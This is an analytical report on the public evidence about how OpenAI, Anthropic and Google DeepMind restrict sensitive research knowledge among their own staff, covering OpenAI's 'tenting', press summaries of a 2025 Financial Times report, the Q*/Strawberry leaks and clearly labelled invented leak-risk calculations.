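# How frontier AI labs restrict knowledge among their own staff: the public evidence since 2023

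## What compartmentalization is and what it protects

Compartmentalization is the practice of dividing sensitive information so that each person holds only some of it. Governments use it for classified material and companies use it for trade secrets. Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Since 2023, journalists, former employees and the labs themselves have described limits on which staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may see or discuss sensitive research. Such limits fit poorly with the habits of AI researchers, who change employers often and like to talk about their work.

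The labs need to protect two different assets, the models they have trained and the ideas that went into training them. Much of the confusion in public accounts comes from treating a measure that protects one as if it protected the other.

### Weights and algorithmic secrets

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, describes them as encoding the model's core capabilities. They are stored in very large files. Anyone who copies those files and has the computers to run them has a working copy of the model, even without understanding how it was made.

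An algorithmic secret is an unpublished idea or method that makes training cheaper or models better. Anthropic's term for an innovation that has the same effect as extra computing power is a "compute multiplier", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of limiting who knows about them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, use the word "insights" for much the same thing: novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some insights run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Others fit into a few sentences. Their example of a compact one is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which could have leaked through an overheard phone call. (Google's researchers published it in 2017, so nobody had to eavesdrop.)

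Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, roughly estimated how much data a thief would need to take to steal a frontier model's weights or a lab's ideas. The weights would be about 2 terabytes. A thief seeking ideas would do well with 1 kilobyte a month, roughly a long paragraph, if it came from the most useful 10 kilobytes the lab had produced in that time. Dean calls this a difference of around a million times, but the two figures differ by a factor of about two billion. Dean also guessed that around 1,000 employees had fairly broad access to such ideas and could probably reproduce them from memory. These are a forecaster's estimates from April 2025, and no lab supplied them.

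The difference in size determines which controls work. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists the large size of the weights as one of the defender's two main advantages. An egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a data centre, relies on that size. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave the building, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, Dean's 2 terabytes would take at least 200 days to get out. A 1-kilobyte note would use only a ten-millionth of one day's allowance, and a researcher who remembers the idea can describe it to someone in person without using the network.

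Conversely, restricting knowledge of the training recipe does not by itself protect the finished weights. Even if a lab split the recipe among so many teams that no engineer could reconstruct it, a system administrator who understood none of it could still make a working copy of the weights if the server permitted it.

Some measures help protect both model weights and intellectual property. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) counts insiders among the most significant risks to both, and cites RAND's advice to reduce the number of people with access to sensitive systems. Weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, so a lab that wants to protect its ideas has to guard its weights too.

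Stolen weights give a thief one model, which is useful at once but which newer models will overtake. A stolen idea can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had obtained the method before publication could have made all its own models more usable. Ideas also lose value when competitors find them independently, which may happen within weeks or not for years, and the lab can't know which in advance.

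Ideas have probably had less protection than weights, though the evidence for this is mostly expert opinion. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) treat the two as separate problems and call the security of algorithmic secrets "likely more neglected", but they offer no survey of the labs to support this.

### Who knows, who can get in, and who is watching

Need-to-know is the rule that a person gets access only if their task requires it, whatever their rank. The *need-to-know* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as a decision by the holder of information that a specific recipient requires that information to carry out official duties. A security clearance alone is not enough. The U.S. Army's *Access/Control* page tells staff to verify need-to-know, clearance level and a signed nondisclosure agreement before they share anything classified,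 so a general who has clearance but no relevant task does not qualify for access.

Reading someone in means formally admitting them to a restricted project. The *Glossary Handbook*, a reference for people who handle classified material, has an entry for a similar process, "indoctrination" to material with additional security requirements. OpenAI reportedly uses a version called "tenting", in which only approved staff are "in the tent".

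An insider, in the security sense, is an employee or contractor with legitimate access who might leak, steal or be coerced. Malice is optional. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop with 20 specialists, who worried a great deal about employees letting things slip in casual conversation or at conferences. (Journalists also use "insider" for an unnamed source within a company, which is a looser meaning.)

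Compartmentalization means limiting who knows something. Accounts of secrecy at the labs often conflate it with limits on who can reach a system or a room, and with monitoring of the people who have access. A fingerprint lock on an office door keeps strangers out, but everyone inside may still know everything. Software that logs downloads may detect a theft in progress or help trace a leak later, but it doesn't limit what staff know.

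The confusion comes partly from the official definitions. The *Glossary Handbook* defines "access" as the ability and opportunity to obtain knowledge. An older edition of NIST's *Glossary of Key Information Security Terms* defines it as the ability to use a system's resources. The *Need To Know* page from Fraunhofer, the German research organization, collects several definitions of that term, one of which extends it to equipment and physical locations. So a sentence such as "the company restricts access on a need-to-know basis" could describe a locked folder, a locked door or a rule about what employees may tell each other.

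Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put membership lists and codewords for each compartment under compartmentalization, biometric locks under access control, and tools that flag unusual behaviour by staff under insider threats. These categories overlap somewhat, since the software that checks a login often also enforces the compartment.

In their running example, a team at a fictional lab has found a training recipe that saves a great deal of computing power. Dr. Chen, who works on a different team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. Under a need-to-know custom, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends her a summary of how efficiency varies with the data but not the recipe itself. With formal compartments,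 the teams have codewords, an authorized researcher prepares the summary, and it goes through a channel that records the transfer. All three arrangements give Dr. Chen her answer, but they differ in how much an attacker would learn by taking over her account.

Informal compartmentalization depends on people being willing to say no to colleagues. The U.S. Marine Corps tells staff in its guidance to avoid classified talk in hallways, cafeterias and lifts, but acknowledges that this is hard because people naturally want to be friendly and helpful. Researchers trying to solve the same problem presumably want that at least as much.

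### An invented example

Suppose a firm has 1,000 staff, each with an independent 0.1% chance per year of leaking whatever they know (both numbers are made up). If all of them know the full training recipe, the chance that nobody leaks it within a year is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance that it leaks is about 63%.

Now the firm divides the recipe into five secrets and tells each one to 20 people. Three people know all five secrets, and the other 17 people told each secret know only that one, so 5 × 17 + 3 = 88 people know something and 912 know nothing. The chance that at least one secret leaks is 1 − 0.999^88, or about 8.4%. The chance that someone who knows the whole recipe leaks it is 1 − 0.999^3, or about 0.3%.

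If the firm had cut the number of people with access from 1,000 to 88 but told all 88 everything, the risk to the whole recipe would have dropped to 8.4%. Dividing the recipe among them lowers the risk further, to 0.3%, and that figure depends entirely on how many people at the top have all five pieces.

The 0.1% might well be too low. Dean assumed that about 0.5% of the employees with privileged access at the leading US lab were already passing secrets to a foreign rival, as spies or under coercion. Dean based this starting share on a rough count of spies in the Manhattan Project and had it peak at 1% in 2026. Dean's figure is the share of staff compromised at a given time, while the 0.1% is a yearly chance, so the columns below aren't strictly comparable, but they show how much the assumption matters.

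| Group | People | At least one leaks in a year (invented 0.1%) | At least one already compromised (Dean's 0.5%) | At least one already compromised (Dean's 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all knowing the full recipe | 1,000 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Holders of at least one secret | 88 | 8.4% | 36% | 59% |
| Holders of all five secrets | 3 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 3% |

Under Dean's assumptions, the divided firm should expect to lose part of its recipe fairly often, but it benefits because it rarely loses the whole recipe.

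The model leaves out a lot, and most of the omissions make compartmentalization look more effective than it is. Someone who knows one secret and can see how the finished AI model behaves may guess a second. The model also treats leaks as independent, which puts the chance that all five secrets escape in one year without any help from the three people at the top at around one in a billion. That chance would be far higher if a foreign intelligence service set out to recruit one person from each team. The 20 people who hold a secret also change over time, and those who leave take the idea with them.

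Outside hacking doesn't fit the model, because hackers target accounts and servers. If all five secrets are in the same document store, one stolen administrator's password may expose all of them. A shared AI tool can have a similar effect. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (2025) describes a hypothetical trading company that keeps its teams' code separate but trains a single code-completion model on all of it. Any employee might then get that tool to reproduce code they aren't allowed to see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include the same leak in their list of 44 routes of attack.

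The example of the invented firm also leaves out the costs of compartmentalization. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends separating the teams that build different stages of a lab's data filters, so that no insider understands the complete pipeline. It concedes that this lowers productivity, might produce worse filters, and concentrates power in the few researchers who see everything. In the invented firm, those researchers are the three people in the bottom row.

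### Four questions for any source

Outsiders can't observe the labs' compartmentalization directly, so what they know of it comes from people with a stake in the matter. A company wants to look secure to customers and governments, and has good reason to keep the details vague. A former employee may have a grievance or a nondisclosure agreement. Barnett and Scher work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI development, and tight control of algorithmic secrets would serve that aim.

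Compartmentalization makes it harder to judge whether a speaker has first-hand knowledge of a lab's restrictions. An employee outside a restricted project may know only that access is restricted, while an employee inside may know that project's rules and assume that the rest of the company works the same way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the basic measures in their framework, but this is a guess about practice in a report meant to describe what protection would require.

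It also matters whether the measure is in place or only promised. Company documents mix "we do", "we are implementing" and "we will", and a later summary may describe all three as current practice.

The last question is whether anyone outside the lab has checked its restrictions, which is harder to do for knowledge than for buildings or networks. An auditor can test a door lock or try to send a large file past a limit on outbound data. To find out who knows a training technique, the auditor would have to question staff, and would probably have to learn the technique to do so.

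## Press reports from unnamed insiders: OpenAI's tenting and office controls

Much of the public account of secrecy inside OpenAI comes from a July 2025 Financial Times article, "OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats", which relied on several unnamed people close to the company. The article is paywalled, and its findings have circulated mostly through summaries by other outlets. This section relies on those summaries, which disagree on several points.

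OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* carries the opening of the article. OpenAI, then worth $300 billion, had overhauled its security to protect its intellectual property from corporate espionage, after claiming that Chinese rivals had targeted it. The unnamed people mentioned stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. One of them, who was close to the security team, said OpenAI had been "aggressively" expanding its security personnel and practices. "Close to" could describe a current researcher, a former manager, a contractor or an investor, and they would know very different amounts about what one research team may tell another.

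### Tenting and the o1 project

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes tenting, a system that gives information about a project only to people read in to it and restricts the sharing of code and data, and even conversations, between teams. The restriction on conversations matters most for algorithmic secrets. Tenting is the only measure in the article that directly limits what staff may know, rather than which rooms and machines they can reach.

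The summaries illustrate the system with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry, but they differ on what the rule was. In Design & Reuse's *OpenAI scales security to protect IP from Chinese foreign espionage threats* (2025), a repost from the news site Cryptopolitan, staff had to confirm that the people they dealt with were in the same tent, and had to avoid the subject in open office areas unless they were certain. McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, and Dataconomy (2025) have a simpler rule, under which only people with clearance for the project could discuss it in shared areas. (McKay adds that everyone else had to keep quiet or talk elsewhere, though people outside the project presumably had little to say about it.)

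If the rule only limits who may talk about o1, three members of the tent can discuss it at lunch while a colleague from another team sits at the next table. They can't if the rule also requires them to make sure that everyone within earshot is in the tent. This stricter version resembles the U.S. Army's instruction to verify a recipient's need-to-know before sharing anything classified.

Checking that everyone within earshot was in the tent would be awkward in an open office. In the invented firm from the previous section, 88 of the 1,000 staff know at least part of a secret recipe. If those 88 formed a single tent and everyone sat at random, the chance that a tent member's three nearest neighbours were all in the tent would be less than one in a thousand. The team would have to sit together or find a closed room. Its members would also need a way to learn who else was in the tent, and the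 summaries don't explain how OpenAI handled that. A list open to all staff would show the whole company who worked on the secret project, while asking a colleague directly would reveal that there was a secret.

The reports describe the scope of OpenAI's system differently. SiliconANGLE refers to "key initiatives", Design & Reuse to top-tier research projects, and Dataconomy to sensitive algorithms and new products. The only project they name is o1. The reports are decent evidence that OpenAI tented at least one important project, but weak evidence about how many others it tented.

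City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that even senior staff were separated from one another depending on the project. This would fit a need-to-know rule, but the fuller summaries don't include this detail, and it may be City AM's own interpretation.

### Rooms, machines and new hires

Design & Reuse reports that the fingerprint scanners control entry to certain rooms at the San Francisco office, and SiliconANGLE reports that they guard sensitive labs. A scanner could support a tent if everyone admitted to the room works on the same project, since it would keep other colleagues from seeing the whiteboards or overhearing conversations. None of the accounts describes how OpenAI assigned the rooms.

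OpenAI also moved some of its technology onto isolated computers. SiliconANGLE writes that portions of the infrastructure are "air-gapped", with no connection to outside networks, while Design & Reuse writes that "much of" the proprietary technology is kept this way. To steal from an air-gapped machine, a thief has to reach it in person or recruit someone who can. The summaries don't specify whether OpenAI keeps weights, code or written research offline. It can't keep all of the weights offline, because the servers that run the models for customers over the internet need copies.

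According to Design & Reuse, OpenAI's deny-by-default egress policy blocks systems from connecting to the internet without specific approval, to keep the model weights from leaking. The policy restricts machines rather than what staff know, and someone who can use an approved connection might still get data out through it.

An air-gapped computer has no outgoing connections, so an egress policy would have nothing to block. If the Financial Times was right about both measures, OpenAI must apply them to different systems, keeping some machines fully offline and connecting others under tight rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* treats the two as one measure, describing internal systems that stay offline until someone approves internet access.

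OODA Loop reports that OpenAI is vetting "staff" more closely, while Design & Reuse refers to tighter screening of new hires, which would leave out people who already have access. Neither explains what the company looks for. Both Design & Reuse and City AM raise the concern that a campaign against Chinese espionage could turn into suspicion of employees of Asian descent, who make up a large share of Silicon Valley's technical workforce. If OpenAI screened by nationality, it would lose good researchers and miss any spy whose nationality did not raise suspicion.

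OpenAI also increased security at its data centres, which mainly protects model weights and the machines themselves. The Decoder mentions stricter entry rules. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, interprets "physical security" as "presumably meaning security guards". Both could be guesses at what the same short phrase in the Financial Times meant.

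Two appointments are the easiest parts of the story to check. OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey from the data company Palantir as chief information security officer in October 2024, and in the same year it appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, to its board. OpenAI took security seriously enough to make these appointments, but they don't show what any researcher is allowed to know.

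For every measure except tenting, the summaries credit the Financial Times or its "people close to" OpenAI as a group, so nobody outside the newspaper can tell whether one person or several described the fingerprint scanners, for example.

### From 2024 to the easing of the rules

OpenAI was tightening its security well before DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released its R1 model in January 2025. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (July 2024) says OpenAI and Anthropic were "already locking down their technical operations", though that phrase could cover almost any measure. It also quotes OpenAI's Matt Knight, who said the company began investing in security years before ChatGPT. McKay says the changes reported by the Financial Times began in the summer of 2024, and OODA Loop says they accelerated after DeepSeek's release.

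OpenAI was tenting projects before DeepSeek's R1 existed, which contradicts a popular account of how the practice began. Design & Reuse attributes a "widespread internal clampdown" to the DeepSeek episode and presents tenting as one of the resulting new policies, but its example is the Strawberry project, a model OpenAI developed in 2024. DeepSeek may have led OpenAI to tent more projects.

The rules then loosened, or at least changed. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, as quoted by SiliconANGLE. The same person added that "more people are being read in on the things they need to be", without getting access to other things. Design & Reuse prints only the first part, so anyone who read only that version would think the strict rules were still in force.

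Under "everything or nothing", a researcher who needs one result from a tented project has to learn the whole project or go without. Under the later arrangement, as this person describes it, the researcher can get just that result. The change surely eased the restrictions for staff, but it could also protect the complete recipe better than the strict version did.

The invented firm shows why. When 88 people knew everything, its yearly risk of losing the whole recipe was about 8.4%. Suppose it now splits the recipe into five secrets and tells each one to 50 people, including three who know all five. The number who know something rises to 5 × 47 + 3 = 238, and the yearly chance that at least one secret leaks rises to about 21%, but the chance that one of the three leaks the full recipe is only 0.3%.

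Whether OpenAI gained in this way depends on whether it took full access away from some people or only gave partial access to others. In the second case, everyone who had full access still has it, and the change adds risk in exchange for letting people do their work. The quotation is compatible with both cases.

SiliconANGLE also reports that compartmentalization made it harder for teams to collaborate and slowed development, and City AM writes of frustrated teams. These effects are plausible, but the only direct testimony in either article is one person's complaint about the rules getting "very tight", and neither gives a figure for the delay.

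### Whether the measures fit the motive

OpenAI accused the start-up DeepSeek of distillation, training its own model on the outputs of OpenAI's. DeepSeek had not commented on the accusation. McKay reports that OpenAI believed it had evidence and that David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence", but also notes that such copying would be hard to prove.

Even if the accusation was correct, tenting could not have prevented the distillation. A company can distil a model by opening accounts and asking a great many questions, without knowing who worked on the model or how. Fingerprint scanners wouldn't stop this, and neither would an egress rule on the machines that store the weights, because the rule has to let answers reach paying customers.

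The defences that might work sit between the model and its users. OpenAI could look for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions, check who its customers are, limit how much each can extract, or show less of a model's step-by-step reasoning. All of these have drawbacks, since some legitimate customers also send huge numbers of systematic questions. According to OODA Loop, OpenAI did add measures against distillation after the DeepSeek episode, but the brief doesn't describe them. The problem evidently continued, since OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a post from 30 September 2026 titled "Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign".

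DeepSeek's release may have made OpenAI stricter with its own staff by changing what the company thought a rival could do. McKay recalls the surprise that a Chinese start-up had built such capable models so cheaply. A leaked idea is a bigger loss when a rival can exploit it, and R1 was good evidence that DeepSeek could. The release could therefore have sped up tenting even though tenting had no bearing on the distillation. The anonymous remark that DeepSeek "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous" is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

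The other measures make more sense as a response to theft. Offline machines, the egress policy and guarded data centres make it harder to steal weights. Vetting and tenting reduce the risk from an employee who works for someone else, and tenting also limits what an employee who talks too much can reveal. In 2024, US authorities had warned technology start-ups that China and other adversaries were trying harder to get their data. That warning fits the timing of these measures better than DeepSeek does.

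Wilkins suggests that OpenAI may have been more worried about Meta, which was then recruiting its researchers with sign-on offers that reportedly reached nine figures. Tenting would limit what departing researchers could take with them. But Wilkins dates the recruiting drive to the weeks before the article, about a year after the tightening began, so it can't be why OpenAI introduced tenting, though it could be a reason to keep it. The same is true of Wilkins' other possible explanation, a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense that OpenAI had signed about a month before the article.

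An OpenAI spokesperson told the Financial Times that the company was "investing heavily in our security and privacy programs" because it wanted to lead the industry, and OpenAI denied that any single incident had prompted the changes. This doesn't contradict the unnamed people, who described a programme that began in 2024 and sped up in January 2025. It also doesn't confirm what they said about tents or fingerprints, because the part of the statement that City AM quotes could equally describe a company with none of these measures.

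### How the details grew

The summaries overstate the original. The original's narrower wording is probably more accurate, because writers who condense a story tend to drop words such as "certain" and "portions of" and have little reason to invent them.

| Subject | Narrower version | Broader version |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint scans | Certain rooms in San Francisco (Design & Reuse) | Around the company's offices, along with airlocks (Wilkins) |
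| Offline systems | Portions of the infrastructure (SiliconANGLE) | The company's computers (Wilkins) |
| Tenting | Key initiatives such as o1 (SiliconANGLE) | Every project, with access only by specific clearance (The Decoder) |
| OpenAI's denial | No specific incident caused the changes (The Decoder) | The changes are not a response to its competition (Design & Reuse) |

Wilkins's strangest addition is airlocks like those in industrial cleanrooms, which do not appear in any of the fuller summaries. The detail may have started as a misreading of "air-gapped", a term for computers isolated from outside networks. Wilkins also says that all of OpenAI's computers were cut off from the internet, but the company would struggle to run ChatGPT or use email that way.

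City AM combines two measures that the other accounts describe separately, reporting that OpenAI now develops sensitive projects, including o1, in offline "tented" research zones. But o1 was already the previous year's model by July 2025. City AM also seems to count OpenAI among the Magnificent Seven, a group of large publicly traded technology companies, although OpenAI was privately owned. The Decoder includes Stuckey among security experts with military backgrounds, but the only former employer it names is Palantir.

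TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* reports that fingerprint scans are used for access to "offices". It cites TechCrunch for its account of the o1 rule, so that account is one step further from the original sources than TechCrunch's. AI News describes OpenAI as "declining to comment publicly", although the company had given the Financial Times a statement.

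All this copying can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. A search for OpenAI's fingerprint scanners turns up many articles reporting that they exist, all of which go back to the same newspaper. If its source was wrong about the scanners, every one of those articles is wrong too. TechRadar did try to find out more by asking OpenAI, which did not respond.

The Financial Times is a careful newspaper and had several sources, so the core of its report is probably right. The evidence supports a tent around o1, scanners on some doors, some offline machines and a strict egress rule on some systems, but not the claim that OpenAI seals every project off from every other. Later reporting also suggests that the company doesn't do this.

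### Dismissals and an open code repository

In 2025 OpenAI also dismissed some members of its insider-risk team, which works to keep model weights and other proprietary details from reaching outsiders. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* relays a report of the dismissals by The Information, a technology news site. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals, though it did not confirm tenting, and said it needed to adapt to a wider set of threats as it grew.

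This is hard to reconcile with the claim of aggressive expansion, because a company adding security staff as fast as it could would not be expected to let go of specialists in the risk it was worried about. Still, companies often replace a team while expanding the department around it, and Zafar doesn't say how many people left or stayed. An insider-risk team also monitors people who already have access, so OpenAI could shrink it without giving anyone new access. If the company did cut back its monitoring, though, it would have to rely more on the tents.

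The main independent account is a Reuters story from November 2026, carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that information was widely available inside the company. OpenAI stored most of its code in a single shared repository, or "monorepo", and anyone with access to the code could look up many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. It had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Some employees had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and some of those who complained to management came away thinking that it cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

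This seems to nearly contradict the Financial Times report, but both could be true if OpenAI tented a few projects and left the rest open, as OpenAI's reply suggests. The company told the agency that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. One of the five people agreed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work. This is partial confirmation of the general practice, some of it on the record, although neither the company nor this person appears to have used the word "tenting" or said when the change happened.

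The monorepo might also reveal something about tented work. A new training method has to run on the company's ordinary software, and engineers may have to change that software to accommodate it. If the method is in a locked repository but the changes are in the shared one, a colleague could learn something from them. The monorepo's size and untidiness may once have discouraged people from looking, but AI agents can now search that much code, so broad access reveals more than it did when people had to read the code themselves.

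Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, describes how researchers at the security start-up Hacktron went from a bug in OpenAI's community forum, through an employee's account, to the company's monorepo (its shared code repository) in under 72 hours. They stopped without reading the source code. Although they had not set out to test OpenAI's need-to-know rules, their route shows that those rules matter against hackers as well as disloyal staff.

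By then OpenAI was making changes again. Two people told the agency that a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, had taken charge of an effort to secure internal systems, and one of them said he had reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. OpenAI probably wouldn't have needed this effort if the 2025 overhaul had been as complete as some summaries made it sound.

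A dispute between OpenAI and three of its former researchers in the autumn of 2026 suggests that staff were unsure of the rules on sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports the company's claim that the three had broken its protocols. In a public letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied that they had acted within the working norms of the time and that colleagues no longer knew what was allowed. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

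The letter is mostly about working with outside safety organizations, so the rules may have concerned what staff tell outsiders rather than each other. But tenting has the same weakness, because it relies on researchers to judge during a conversation what they may say and to whom. People who are unsure of the rule and afraid for their jobs will probably say less than it allows.

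## Codenamed projects and leaks: the case of Strawberry

OpenAI's reasoning project Strawberry is probably the best-documented secret at any frontier lab. Reporters had been writing about it for almost ten months when the company released it as o1 on 12 September 2024. Its names, purpose and planned uses reached the press before the release, but the details of its training did not. The record can therefore support either the conclusion that OpenAI keeps secrets well or the conclusion that it keeps them badly.

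### From Q* to o1

The first leak came out of OpenAI's boardroom crisis. On 22 November 2023, the day after Sam Altman returned as chief executive, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) described a letter in which several researchers warned the board of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The story named a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve some maths problems at the level of a grade-school pupil. Reuters did not name its two main sources and never saw the letter, and The Verge soon reported that the board had not received one. Around the same time, The Information published a less alarming story, which reported that Q* could solve maths problems it hadn't seen before.

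OpenAI declined to comment. One of Reuters' sources said that an internal message from Mira Murati, a senior executive, had acknowledged the project, while a spokesperson said she had only alerted staff to the news stories. Altman more or less confirmed the project when he called Q* an "unfortunate leak". The Decoder pointed out that he had no need to do so if the story was made up. In a 2024 interview covered in Al-Sibai's *Sam Altman Shuts Down Q* Questions*, he admitted that OpenAI was "not a good company at keeping secrets", then refused to discuss Q*.

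Reuters received a copy of an internal OpenAI document in May 2024 and published its account in July as *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’*, which identified Strawberry as the new name for Q*. According to the document, OpenAI wanted models that could plan ahead, browse the web on their own for what it called "deep research", and carry out long tasks using a "computer-using agent". It also planned to test them on the work of software and machine learning engineers. OpenAI released a product and a model under those two names in early 2025, so the leak revealed parts of its product plans about six months in advance.

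In late August, The Information cited two people "involved in the effort" who said researchers hoped to launch Strawberry in a chatbot that autumn. Its newsletter that day reported that OpenAI was using Strawberry to produce training data for its next flagship model, Orion, a codename new to the public. The newsletter also reported, citing one person with direct knowledge of the meetings, that Altman's team had shown Strawberry to US national security officials. In *OpenAI Has Demonstrated "Strawberry" AI Capabilities to U.S. National Security Officials*, McKay connected this with OpenAI's announced plan to give the government early access to new models.

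The last leak was about the release date. Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release 'Strawberry' for ChatGPT in two weeks, Information reports* (2024) relayed a story based on two people who had tested the model. OpenAI released it two days later, and Metz's *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* (2024) confirmed that o1 was the model known inside the company as Strawberry.

| Published | Time before release | What became public | Sources |
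|---|---|---|---|
| 22 November 2023 | 295 days | The name Q* and its progress in maths | Two people familiar with the matter |
| Mid-July 2024 | About two months | The name Strawberry, its planned uses, the stage of training involved and a resemblance to published work | An internal document and unnamed people |
| 27 August 2024 | 16 days | The planned chatbot, the showing to officials, and Orion | Two people involved in the effort, and one who knew of the meetings |
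| 10 September 2024 | 2 days | A launch within two weeks | Two people who had tested the model |

These intervals are measured from publication, but the leaks happened earlier. Reuters had the document behind its July report by May, so a rival who obtained it at the same time would have had at least three months' notice of the release.

Some of this publicity may have suited OpenAI. Four people told Reuters that the company had been privately telling developers and other outsiders that much better reasoning was on the way. Altman posted a picture of strawberries in August, when OpenAI was looking for investors. Since the company was itself hinting at the project, not every story about it can be blamed on disloyal staff.

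### What stayed secret

One of Reuters's sources said Strawberry involved post-training, the stage when a lab adapts a model already trained on a very large body of general data. A source also compared it with the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, a method Stanford researchers developed in 2022. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers. The researchers keep the reasoning that led to correct answers, train the model on it, and repeat the process with the improved model.

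A comparison like that could save a rival a lot of time. Suppose a rival has 20 plausible research directions, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test (the numbers are invented). Trying them in random order, it would take 10.5 months on average to find the one that works. If the comparison narrowed the list to four, the average would fall to 2.5 months. The rival would still have to make the method work at scale, which could easily take longer than the search.

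Other pieces of the idea were public too. The August reporting mentioned test-time computation, which means letting a model spend longer on a problem before it answers. Metz recalled that OpenAI had published a paper in May 2023 on rewarding a model for each correct step of a solution. By the summer of 2024, an attentive researcher could have worked out roughly what OpenAI was doing, but not the algorithm, the training data, or whatever OpenAI had learned about making these ideas work together.

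OpenAI kept much of that back even after the release. *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) collects what it did disclose. OpenAI used a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" to teach o1 to use its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, productively. The model's results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning from customers, though it charged them for it, and cited "competitive advantage" as one reason. Willison took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on the reasoning. If so, hiding it was a defence against distillation rather than a restriction on staff.

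The secret didn't stay valuable for long. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after o1 and 14 months after the first Q* stories, with a paper on how it had used reinforcement learning to train the model. Secrecy may have delayed OpenAI's rivals for some of those 14 months, but they might have needed most of that time anyway.

### "Even within OpenAI"

Reuters reported in July 2024, citing one unnamed person, that how Strawberry worked was "a tightly kept secret even within OpenAI". This is evidence, from when the project was still under way, that OpenAI restricted knowledge of it among employees. The Financial Times report on tenting appeared a year later, so it can't have influenced the Reuters story, though the two news organizations could have spoken to the same person.

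The statement doesn't specify how many people knew the method or whether there was a list of them. It could describe either a formal tent or a close-knit team that kept its work to itself. If the person was outside the project, they may only have known that nobody would tell them how it worked.

The internal document is weak evidence that OpenAI was separating Strawberry's method from the plans for using it. The document described what Strawberry was meant to do but not how it would do it, though planning documents often leave out technical details anyway.

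What Strawberry could do was apparently much more widely known than how it worked. Two people told Reuters that they had watched demonstrations of what OpenAI staff said was Q*. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI showed a research project with "human-like reasoning skills" at an all-staff meeting in the same week as the July story, though Reuters couldn't establish whether the project was Strawberry. Sharing more about the model's abilities than its workings is sensible, because colleagues planning a product need to know what the model can do, and a demonstration reveals much less than the training code.

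### What a codename hides

A codename hides a project from people who overhear the name without knowing what it means, but it doesn't limit who may be told. Microsoft called Windows 95 "Chicago" while developing it, and much of the computer industry knew what the name meant. A report that a lab has a codenamed project is therefore very weak evidence of compartmentalization unless it also gives some idea of who had access.

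The best codenames have no connection to the work, so they give outsiders nothing to guess from. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said after the release of o1 that the team had picked "strawberry" at random. "Q*" was a poorer choice, because it reminded outsiders of Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, and A*, an algorithm for finding the shortest path. Within days they were guessing, perhaps wrongly, how OpenAI might have combined the two. Changing the name to Strawberry fixed this until Reuters linked the new name to Q*.

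Most later codenames are not evidence of how widely a project was known inside a lab. In spring 2026, for example, The Information wrote about an OpenAI model called "Spud" and an Anthropic agent called "Kairos", but either name could belong to a project known to ten people or to the whole company.

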